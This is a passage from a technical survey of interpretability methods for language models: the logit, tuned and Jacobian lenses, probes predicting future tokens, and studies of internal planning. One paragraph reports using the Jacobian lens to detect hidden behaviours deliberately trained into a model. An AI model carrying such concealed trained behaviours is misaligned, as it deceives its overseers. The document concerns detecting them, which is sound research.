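The unembedding has one column per token, so a concept whose name takes two tokens can never be a single entry in a readout. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object with gravity strong enough to trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate step is "black hole". In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens's closest match was "black", ranked eighth. Like the logit lens,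 it can't distinguish "black hole" from "black coffee". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't help, because "hole black" would have the same sum.

Completing a phrase by hand from its first token doesn't show that the hidden state held the whole phrase, because the prompt and that token can make the rest easy to guess. With a prompt about gravity and light, nearly anyone would turn "black" into "black hole", whatever the hidden state held. When Gong and colleagues gave five models the prompt and the correct first token, the models supplied the rest of the concept in 89.9% of cases, and a person could probably do about as well.

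Readouts get worse when a concept's name takes more tokens. Gurnee and colleagues used 126 prompts, each with an unstated step whose name was one to four tokens long. The Jacobian lens often found steps with single-token names, but its success dropped sharply as the names got longer. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help. In a transcript that involved blackmail, the top entries included "black" and "ext", and in a question that depended on photosynthesis, the best entry was "phot".

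Gong and colleagues try to get around the limit by proposing whole phrases that begin with highly ranked tokens and scoring a separate vector for each phrase. Across 2,400 prompts per model, the right phrase made the top ten in 36.6% or 54.5% of cases, depending on the lens that supplied the first tokens. When they added the right phrase to the candidates, the rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%. So in many of the failures, the state did match the concept, and the phrase was missing from the top ten only because the method hadn't proposed it.

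The tokenizer therefore partly determines which plans a lens can show. If the tokenizer split "accountant" into "account" and "ant", the best possible readout at "is" would list "account". That token could equally begin "accounting" or reflect "financial records" earlier in the sentence.

Even a list of complete words omits the relations between them. Gurnee and colleagues note that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected. The same words could appear with the thought that spiders have eight legs or with a question about whether they do.

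### Later layers may reverse an answer

A readout can describe a middle state correctly and still mispredict what the model will write. Suppose that the toy model's middle state is (2, 0), there is no rotation, and the last layer adds (−2, 2). The lens correctly gives "cat" for the middle state, but the model outputs "dog". Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never rank at the top.

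*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* looked for such reversals in letter counting, a task that small models find hard. A typical prompt was "The number of p's in apple is", and the right answers were spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Some almost always answered "1", and others spread their answers almost evenly.

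Even so, linear probes recovered the correct count from the state at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy at most layers. The test words did not appear in the probes' training data, and the probes could recover the count whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was even higher for letters within single tokens, above 90% in the early layers. But it stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, so some of the information apparently does not reach that position.

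To see what happened to the rest, the researchers applied the logit lens to about 100 wrongly answered prompts per model. At each layer, they measured how far the probability of the model's eventual answer exceeded that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last layer's feedforward network, then by 9 in the last layer's attention and 8 in its feedforward network. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the increase, about 7.5 points, came from the last feedforward network. The researchers interpret this as active suppression of the correct answer.

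The choice of prompts accounts for part of that result. If a model answers wrongly, the gap has to open at some layer, and a last layer that merely settles on "1" will open it even if no earlier layer favoured the right count. Two things make suppression a more plausible interpretation. Drift is a minor worry this close to the output, and activation patching also supported suppression for one attention head in Qwen's final layer. Copying that head's activity from an intact prompt into an altered one should have helped restore the right answer, but it made that answer less likely. However, the researchers call patching less precise than the lens for isolating suppression.

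### False sightings and false absences

These mechanisms cause two kinds of error. A false sighting is a word that appears in the readout although the state doesn't encode it and the model isn't about to use it. A false absence is a word that is missing from the readout although the state encodes it. In the first toy example, "dog" is a false sighting and the low rank of "cat" is a false absence. Token bias and the forced winner mostly cause false sightings, while long names mostly cause false absences. A correct reading of the middle layer also becomes a false sighting if later layers reverse it and someone takes it for the model's answer.

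Better lenses reduce these errors, but the words in a readout can still differ from what the model encodes. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose in the Jacobian lens's readouts. They also used a probe that distinguished real Python from other code, with the directions that the lens reads removed, and its score barely changed. The word reflected the instruction, so a reader would have been wrong to take it as the model's identification of the code. On past-tense sentences, by contrast, a similar probe for tense rose by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. In a related test, "past" never appeared in the readout, but the model still used the tense to continue a passage correctly.

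How clear a readout looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it is correct. In the toy model, the lens gives "dog" 87%, which measures how well the state lines up with the unembedding column for that word, not how likely the model is to output it. Related words in neighbouring cells can make a wrong readout more convincing, because a reader can easily connect them into a story. A garbled readout is just as inconclusive. The state may contain nothing that can be put into words, it may store a concept along another direction, or it may be a vector like the one that made Llama name the right capital 88% of the time.

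Interventions can distinguish some of these cases. In the toy model, patching the state (0, 2) into other runs at the same layer would make the model output "cat" each time, even though projecting that state directly onto the vocabulary gives "dog".

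## Fitted projections: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The plain lens failed on the rotated toy model because it left out the quarter turn that the later layers apply. Someone who knew about the turn could apply it to the middle state before using the unembedding. Fitted lenses try to do this for real models, using one matrix per layer in place of all the layers above it. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both work this way, but researchers obtain the matrix differently for each, and they often return different words for the same hidden state.

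### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $A_\ell$, adds a vector $b_\ell$, and passes the result to the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

A map that multiplies by a matrix and then adds a vector is called affine. The matrix can correct for a rotation, and the vector can supply what the later layers add on average. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $b_\ell$ as zero. With these values, the formula gives the logit lens.

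To train the lens, researchers run the model on ordinary text without changing its weights. At each position they compare the model's final distribution $P$ with the lens's distribution $Q_\ell$, and adjust the map to reduce the KL divergence between them:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q_\ell(w)}\right]$$

In the toy model, $A_\ell$ would learn the quarter turn, and the readout for the state (0, 2) would become 87% "cat". Belrose and colleagues trained their maps for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. They found that learning a new unembedding for each layer instead took longer and often gave worse results. For the largest GPT-2, one layer's map would contain about 2.6 million numbers, while a new unembedding would need 80 million.

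The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, even where the text continues differently. If the text has "an accountant" but the model predicts "a", training pushes the lens towards "a". Training therefore doesn't reward the lens for predicting the text better than the model does.

On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens, with much less bias towards particular tokens. It also gave sensible predictions in the layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B where the logit lens had failed. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, diverging from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than a lens trained on Vicuna. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most influenced the lens from the models, these tended to have a disproportionate effect on the models'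 output too, so the lens was evidently not relying on incidental patterns alone.

### How a good predictor can skip ahead

A lens trained to match the model's output may produce that output too early. Suppose the state at "is" in layer 10 represents only that the text concerns financial records. At layer 30, attention brings in information from the earlier words, and the model computes that "an" comes next. States like the one at layer 10 often precede "an" in the training text, so the tuned lens learns to map them to "an". It then returns "an" twenty layers before the model has computed it. Low divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's output can't reveal this problem, because the learned shortcut helps lower the divergence.

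*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the prompt with "Mars" as its unstated step and "red" as its answer, the tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards, with layers numbered from 0 to 100. On a line of poetry and the face drawn in keyboard characters, it returned whitespace, which was a good prediction of the next token but revealed nothing about the rhyme or the face. Unstated steps such as "Mars" sometimes appeared further down the lens's ranked list of tokens.

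Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity in roughly the first third of the model. When they removed $b_\ell$, the lens's readouts became almost the same as the logit lens's. Since $b_\ell$ is the same for every input, the tuned lens's better predictions in these layers came from a constant correction, not from extra information extracted from the state.

The training target also makes the tuned lens a poor tool for finding planned words. At "is", the target is the next-token distribution, so even if the state encodes "accountant", training pushes the lens to return "an".

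### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It has a matrix but no added vector:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h)$$

In the paper's notation, with softmax included, this is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h))$. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity again gives the logit lens.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. To find one entry, we nudge one coordinate of the hidden state by a tiny amount, run the rest of the model, and divide the change in one coordinate of the final state by the size of the nudge. In practice, researchers compute the slopes by backpropagation, the procedure used in training, with one backward pass for each coordinate of the final state. In the toy model, the slopes are the quarter turn itself:

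$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Jacobian lens therefore returns "cat", as a trained map would. But *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the lens's matrix comes from the model's own local behaviour and is not fitted to make good predictions.

In a real model the slopes depend on the context, and a nudge at one position also affects later positions. The lens takes an average:

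$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,i,\; j \ge i,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}\right]$$

Here $i$ is the position of the nudge and $j$ is the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. For Sonnet 4.5 they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

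Petrowitsch and colleagues note two differences between the published code and the formula. The code sums over the later positions instead of averaging. For sequences of equal length, this may change only the matrix's overall scale, which the final normalisation removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each sequence, because they have unusual statistics and attract a lot of attention whatever they contain.

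In the accountant example, the Jacobian lens avoids most of the tuned lens's shortcut. If we nudge the layer-10 state at "is", attention at layer 30 still brings in nearly the same information from "financial records", so that information adds little to the slope. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* explains the difference similarly. Regression predicts what the model will probably represent at the end, given the present state, so it picks up everything that tends to follow. The Jacobian measures what the model would become more likely to say if it represented a concept slightly more strongly.

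The slope includes anything that later layers compute from the state itself. If they always turned "Mars" into "red", the Jacobian lens would also show "red" instead of "Mars". It usually doesn't skip ahead like this, because it averages over many contexts.

### What averaging keeps and what it loses

The invented numbers below show how much a small nudge along a "Mars" direction might raise the scores of four tokens in different contexts:

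| Context | Mars | red | fourth | rover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question about colour | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A question about the order of the planets | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A report on space missions | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A list of planets | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A Jacobian from the first context alone would translate the direction as "red". Averaging over all four contexts puts "Mars" first, since that is the effect they share. Gurnee and colleagues average to separate a general tendency to say a word from how the concept is used in one prompt.

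However, an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared average and individual Jacobians in four open models and found that they stretch vectors by clearly different amounts. They also show that the lens's response to a direction $v$ is a product of three quantities:

$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

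The first, $a(v)$, is the average size of the effect on the final states. The other two lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau(v)$ is high if the effect points the same way at different later positions, and $\rho_c(v)$ is high if it points the same way in different contexts. The lens therefore gives more weight to features that persist over many words, such as a document's topic, than to features that keep changing, such as part of speech. A direction that has strong but opposite effects in different contexts can almost disappear from the lens's output, so the Jacobian lens may miss a concept that a model uses in an unusual way on one prompt.

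Researchers disagree about how much the average differs from a regression. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, the average slope would equal the slope of the best linear predictor of later final states. The Jacobian lens would then be a kind of regression, and would differ much less from the tuned lens. Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, because a few coordinates take enormous values. Gurnee and colleagues, who use the same theorem to motivate another method, add that the output depends on more than that single state. Both points make an exact match between the two slopes unlikely. Yan and colleagues measured the gap in the open model Qwen3-8B and found it largest in the early layers, which they suggest is why the lens fails there.

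### Words the model may say now or later

At "is", the logit lens scores "accountant" and "an" as competing candidates for the next token. The Jacobian lens also counts effects on all later positions, so "accountant" can rank high because the state makes the word more likely somewhere in the rest of the text. The review gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, where a model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", before it is clear whether the text will call for the word. "Basketball" is a poor guess for the next token, but it is quite likely to come up soon.

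The averaged matrix doesn't encode distance, so the readout doesn't show whether a word will appear two positions ahead, twenty positions ahead, or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" was the top token at several layers, though the sentence mentions no fruit. The readout reflected something the model was disposed to say if the occasion arose, and treating it as a forecast of the text would have been a mistake.

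They also tested this disposition by intervening. As Gong and colleagues write out, the lens gives every token $w$ its own direction at each layer, and the token's score is essentially the dot product of that direction with the hidden state:

$$\mathrm{score}(w) \propto \left\langle J_\ell^{\top}\,\Gamma\,u_w,\; h \right\rangle$$

Here $u_w$ is the token's unembedding vector and $\Gamma$ holds the fixed weights of the final normalisation. Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" to the hidden states of a user's message asking whether the model detected an injected thought. The model didn't write "lightning" until the point in its reply where it reported the thought. It named the injected concept in most trials.

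Although the lens includes every later position, most of what it measures may concern the near future. Yan and colleagues computed the size of the slope for each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs were a position and itself or a neighbour, and others involved a few positions that influence, or depend on, many others. A plan for one word seven positions ahead may affect only one of the positions in the average, so the lens could respond to it only weakly.

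To see which pairs the readouts depend on, they fitted the lens on different subsets, using the same 200 text samples each time. Their test prompts came from six tasks, each with known intermediate concepts. For each prompt they counted the cells of the layer-by-position grid that had such a concept among the top ten tokens:

| Pairs used to fit the lens | Average cells, six tasks | Average cells, poetry |
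|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 | 21.1 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 18.8 |
| Later positions only | 15.0 | 16.9 |

On poetry, the lens fitted only on same-position effects did almost as well as the full lens. So a rhyme word in a readout doesn't show that the lens detected it through its effect on later text. The count also has a weakness, because a lens scores higher by listing the concept in more cells, even where the model isn't using it.

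Gurnee and colleagues' tests on Sonnet 4.5 led the reviewer to a different conclusion. Versions of the lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, and the reviewer attributes the rest of the advantage to later positions. The two results may differ because of the models or the scoring methods, and Yan and colleagues give no logit-lens score for comparison.

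### Comparing the three lenses on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts covering multi-step questions, association, translation, arithmetic with several operations, poetry and typos. Each prompt had one or more known single-token concepts that the model should compute but that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. They read one position per prompt and counted a concept as found if it reached the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They then combined the results across values of $k$ into a score, which is 1 if a lens always ranks the concept first.

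The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step questions and association, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost nothing on association and poetry. For those two sets, the researchers read the state at a full stop or a line break, where the next token gives little information about the concept.

The test leaves out every concept that the model is about to output, and those are the words the tuned lens is trained to find. When the lenses were compared on predicting the next token, the ranking was reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens diverged from the model's output more than even the logit lens did through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens's weaker prediction an advantage, since they did not design it to anticipate the output.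 A more serious limitation of the test is that every prompt calls for the concept being sought. The scores therefore measure how often a lens finds a concept that should be there, but not how often it lists one that the model isn't using.

Interventions gave a similar ranking. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the direction found by either other lens. Swapping one concept's direction for another's also produced the expected new answer more often with the Jacobian lens than with the other two, in models of three sizes.

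The difference between the lenses depends heavily on depth:

| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 (0 to 100) | Behaviour of the lenses |
|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | No two agree, and none gives meaningful words |
| About 38 to 58 | The Jacobian lens begins to find intermediate concepts, while the logit lens mostly doesn't |
| About 62 to 92 | The logit lens finds them too and increasingly agrees with the Jacobian lens, while the tuned lens still gives the output |
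| The last few layers | All three give the next token |

The Jacobian lens thus makes the most difference in the band from about 38 to 58. Above it, the logit lens gives much of the same content without fitting. Gurnee and colleagues say that the tuned lens has not given them any useful signal beyond the other two.

The researchers put the useful range of the Jacobian lens at about 38 to 92. Below 38, the scores look like random noise and the top token almost never matches the model's prediction. Within the range, the same top token tends to persist across neighbouring positions, as expected of a concept that stays relevant for several words. Above 92, the readouts quickly turn into next-token predictions. The limits are approximate because the researchers sampled only 25 layers.

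All these measurements use the lens, so the noise below layer 38 could mean that the lens fails there or that there is nothing there to find. Gurnee and colleagues also ran an experiment that didn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The model seems to change how it represents the input at about that depth, but earlier layers could still contain concepts in a form the lens misses.

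When the researchers varied the number of sequences used to fit the Jacobian lens from 1 to 1,000, it already beat the other two lenses with 10, and more text brought only modest improvements.

### Tests on open models

Anthropic invited the review and gave its author an early draft, so a small team could test the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted it on 25 sequences of 128 tokens, skipping the first four positions. In the tests on translation and typing errors, they could use the lens both to read concepts and to change them. On multi-step questions, swapping the final answer's direction always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept's. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and that they paired concepts with closely related directions, such as France and Paris.

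The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and the reviewer thinks the team may have made a mistake or the model may be too weak. The poetry result matters most for planning because that test checks whether a lens can find a rhyme before the model writes the line. So far the evidence that the Jacobian lens can do this comes mainly from Anthropic's models, although Yan and colleagues also used it to find poetry concepts in Qwen3-8B. The reviewer recommends the lens mainly for suggesting hypotheses and expects many false positives.

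In a worked example on a smaller model, the Jacobian lens revealed a concept at earlier layers than the logit lens, as it did in Claude. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, reports a test of the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24, followed by body parts such as "legs" and "claws". One prompt can't establish how reliable the lens is on Gemma, but it shows that the method can work on a 4-billion-parameter model.

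Petrowitsch and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to find hidden behaviours that someone had trained into Qwen3.5-4B. They compared the altered model's weights with the original's, extracted the main directions of change at each layer, and projected them onto the vocabulary. The Jacobian lens gave the relevant word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely improved the rank after they combined the layers, because unrelated tokens recur across layers.

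They had more success with the J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and combines the averages with adjustable weights. Its backward pass also reduces the noise that builds up across layers. The J++-lens ranked the relevant word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings and put it in the top ten in 11 of them. But unlike the original, it needs labelled examples, because its weights are fitted on tasks with known intermediate steps. Its results therefore depend on how well those examples represent the case being studied.

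### Why the lens failed on GPT-2

In the failed replication on GPT-2, the logit lens outperformed the Jacobian lens at almost every layer. The replication fitted the Jacobian lens on 30 sequences, then measured on 60 other prompts how high each lens ranked the token the model predicted next. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens's median rank was between 1 and 43 at every layer. The Jacobian lens's median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and reached about 5 to 38 only in the last two.

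The author also tested how much probability each lens, applied at layer 9, gave to the tokens at the next five positions. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was worse at all five by 8 to 9 nats, meaning it gave those tokens a probability several thousand times lower. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at the nearest position to about 7.3 at the farthest. It was still smaller than in GPT-2 small at every position, so the figures don't support the author's conclusion, based on this growth, that scale makes the lens worse.

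The result is unlikely to come from fitting the lens on too few prompts. Refitting on 150 sequences left it almost unchanged, with ranks of 11,184, 12,717 and 9,493 in the first three layers. The lens worked with 10 sequences on Sonnet 4.5 and, for some tasks, with 25 on Qwen. In a separate test on GPT-2 medium, the matrix changed little after about 100 sequences, although the early layers needed more text than the later ones.

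The choice of positions to average over made a much bigger difference. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence, as the published code does, improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. Unusual early positions had evidently distorted the matrix. Even with these positions left out, the logit lens still performed far better.

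A LessWrong reader also argued that token frequency partly explains the Jacobian lens's output. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a constant vector, which gives each token a fixed head start in both lenses. In the replication, this head start had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so a lens that extracts nothing from the state can still rank well by listing common words. Subtracting the head start worsened the logit lens's rank at the lowest layer from 43 to 910 and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, out of about 50,000. The logit lens still ranked better at all 11 layers, so frequency inflated both lenses' scores but didn't cause the Jacobian lens's failure.

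The same problem explains why the Jacobian lens appeared to succeed when the author kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries. It won at 7 of the 11 layers, but across all 60 prompts its top token was one of just nine generic filler tokens.

The separate test on GPT-2 medium suggests that the Jacobian lens goes wrong because a few directions in the average Jacobian give too much weight to grammar and punctuation. These directions were about ten times stronger than the direct path that carries a state forward unchanged. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, $J_\ell + \lambda I$, improved next-token agreement at every layer. Some improvement was inevitable, because a larger $\lambda$ brings the lens closer to the logit lens, which was already better. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275, so the Jacobian contained some useful information. The test was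 small, and some results used only 32 samples.

Model size may still play a part. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and leave open whether smaller ones have the same kind of readable concepts. The lens has worked at least partly on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but failed on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million. However, GPT-2 is also much older, and the logit lens works unusually well on it, so this failure can't show that size is the cause.

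Both tests on GPT-2 measured token prediction, not whether the lens finds concepts that a model computes but doesn't write. This is the most important reason for caution. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token on Claude, so the same result on GPT-2 doesn't contradict their main finding. Predicting later tokens is closer to the lens's purpose, so the lens's poor performance on that test is evidence against using it on GPT-2. Running Gurnee and colleagues' six sets of prompts on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and a modern model of similar size, with questions that both can answer, would help separate the effect of model size from effects specific to GPT-2.

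## Predictors trained to recover later text

Training pushes the tuned lens towards predicting the next token, so researchers need a predictor trained to recover later text to test whether the state at "is" also encodes "accountant". The targets of such predictors range from the second token ahead to the subject of the next paragraph.

### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, an early study of this kind, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover up to four tokens from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, the model should continue "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They wanted to know whether the state at "in" encodes "York" and "City" as well as "New".

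They first trained two kinds of linear map. One turns the state at "in" directly into scores for all 50,400 tokens. The other extends the tuned lens across positions by estimating the last-layer state the model will have at a later position, then applying the model's unembedding to that estimate.

Their other approach was to run GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replace the hidden state at its last position, at a single layer, with the one from "in". If the model then writes "New York City", the information must have come from the transplanted state. They also replaced the handwritten prompt with ten vectors that don't have to correspond to words, trained separately for each layer to bring out as much as possible about later tokens.

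The table shows how often each method, at its best layer, matched GPT-J's own output:

| Method | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to token scores | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear map to a later hidden state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant, handwritten prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant, trained prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

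A bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another, scored 20.1% on the second token, and the trained prompt scored more than twice that. The prompt worked best on states from the middle layers, whereas accuracy on the next token peaked at the last layer. It can also return a phrase, which a single lens readout can't. For example, it produced "Back to the Future" from a state near the top of the network at the word "from" in "Marty McFly from".

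Pal and colleagues' figure of 48.4% covers only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the text was more predictable than average. Accuracy on the second token also depended heavily on the model's confidence in the first. It was 26% when that confidence was below 30%, and 95% when it was above 90%.

The transplant methods also receive more than the hidden state. When they predict "York", the text already contains the real token "New", so GPT-J could sometimes get "York" right without the transplanted state. This probably explains why the handwritten prompt does better on the fourth token than on the second, since each step adds another real token. A fairer baseline would have given GPT-J the same prompt and real tokens without the transplant. The linear maps receive only the hidden state, so they better indicate how much easily readable information one state encodes.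 Their best score is 9 points above the bigram model for the second token, and it falls by almost half by the fourth.

*Where's the Plan?* measured the decline at longer distances, using linear probes trained on ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection. A prediction counted as correct if the real token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a list of the most common tokens, at any layer of the three models tested. Similar probes were much better at predicting the last word of a rhyming couplet from about the same distance. However, patching mostly failed to confirm that the models used the information those probes had found.

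### Properties of a whole answer

A writer may know that a story will contain a fox without knowing any of the sentences. Exact tokens are therefore a demanding target, and Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, chose broader ones. They trained probes on the hidden state at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the answer:

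- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- the animal that a story would introduce
- the option that the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether the chosen answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual statement would be correct

They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base versions of the same models. Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. Random guessing gives 25% for the four animals, 20% for the five options and 50% for the two correctness tasks, and the probes beat it on all four of these tasks. Their predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. Probes trained on one set of prompts also worked, usually less well, on another set for the same task.

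The signal in this study spans an entire answer, up to 1,000 tokens long. When Dong and colleagues applied the probes at points along the answer, accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as the model first outlining its answer, then focusing on local wording, and finally approaching the planned content with more context available.

A less interesting explanation is that the probes may simply have worked best at the kinds of position they were trained on. The researchers trained them on states from the end of the prompt and from answers cut off several tokens before the key word. Including these partial answers also makes it less clear that the probes read the answer from the prompt alone, since the text may already contain hints a few words before "fox".

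### The next paragraph

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover the content of a whole paragraph from the hidden states at the paragraph break before it, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It used two methods. The first transplants the states from every layer into a copy of the model whose context contains only a paragraph break, and the copy then generates text. The second trains a linear map from the outputs of the last 12 layers to a vector of 1,024 numbers. SONAR, a separate network that can encode text as such a vector and decode it again, then turns the predicted vector into a paragraph.

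To score the results, they used another model to measure how similar each recovered paragraph was in meaning to the real one:

| Source of the paragraph | Mean similarity to the real one |
|---|---|
| Blank context | 0.20 |
| Transplanted states | 0.43 |
| Blank context plus the first five real tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| Full context, written again | 0.82 |

Pochinkov and colleagues therefore describe the states as encoding about as much information as five tokens of future text. This figure measures how much information the states contain, not how far ahead it extends. Five tokens at the start of a paragraph can reveal its subject, as in one of their examples, which opens with "Understanding your migraine triggers".

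The methods mostly recovered the subject. A language model judged 76% of the linear map's paragraphs to be at least in a related field, compared with 4% of those written from a blank context. Only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 17% of those written from five real tokens. The transplant recovered the subject less often but reached that level of detail in 15% of cases. In one example, the real paragraph described a poetry conference in Toronto in 2015, and the linear map's paragraph described one in Cologne in 2019.

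Predictions beyond the next paragraph were weak. A linear map trained to predict an outline of the whole answer from the hidden states at the end of the prompt got the general field right in 54% of cases, and only 24% of its outlines shared at least minimal details with the real one. In one case, it predicted an outline about small dinosaurs when the real one was about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species.

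The researchers also examined when information about the next paragraph appears, using Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of topics. Text generated from states just before the paragraph break had a similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. When they replaced a token five positions before the break with an artificial break, the similarity averaged 0.45. An early break was thus often enough to bring up the next topic, though this didn't happen in general. The model apparently uses the earlier context to work out much of the next topic when it reaches a break, rather than carrying the topic through the preceding sentence in a form that a transplant can recover.

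### Information shared between early and late states

A probe's score depends partly on the probe. A larger one, or one with more training examples, may do better on the same hidden states. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid this by measuring mutual information, a statistic that describes how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

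$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If $A$ and $B$ each take two values equally often, their mutual information is one bit when they always match and zero when they are independent.

Hidden states have too many dimensions for anyone to estimate these probabilities directly. The researchers therefore trained a network to compress each group of states into one code from a fixed list, and counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. In their main comparison, $A$ summarises everything the model computed over the prompt before the last layer. $B$ summarises the last-layer state at a later position, which determines the token the model writes there.

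Researchers trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3 on artificial tasks, one of which was to continue sentences from an invented grammar. The prompt shared the most information with the hidden state that produces the first new token. Ten positions later, the shared information had fallen to about a fifth of that amount.

The result was different for path-finding, where the prompt lists the connections in a graph and the model has to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Mutual information stayed high along the route. On short routes, the prompt's states shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to a person solving a maze by working back from the exit. How far ahead the signal lasts depends on the task, so a figure from ordinary prose may not apply to a puzzle.

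They also tested whether the states encode routes that the model doesn't take, which none of the probe studies attempted. Each graph had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. On graphs that models with ordinary next-token training solved, the states shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the decoy when routes were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long. However, the model may only have marked the nodes that lead to the goal, which would favour both correct routes even if it never compared them.

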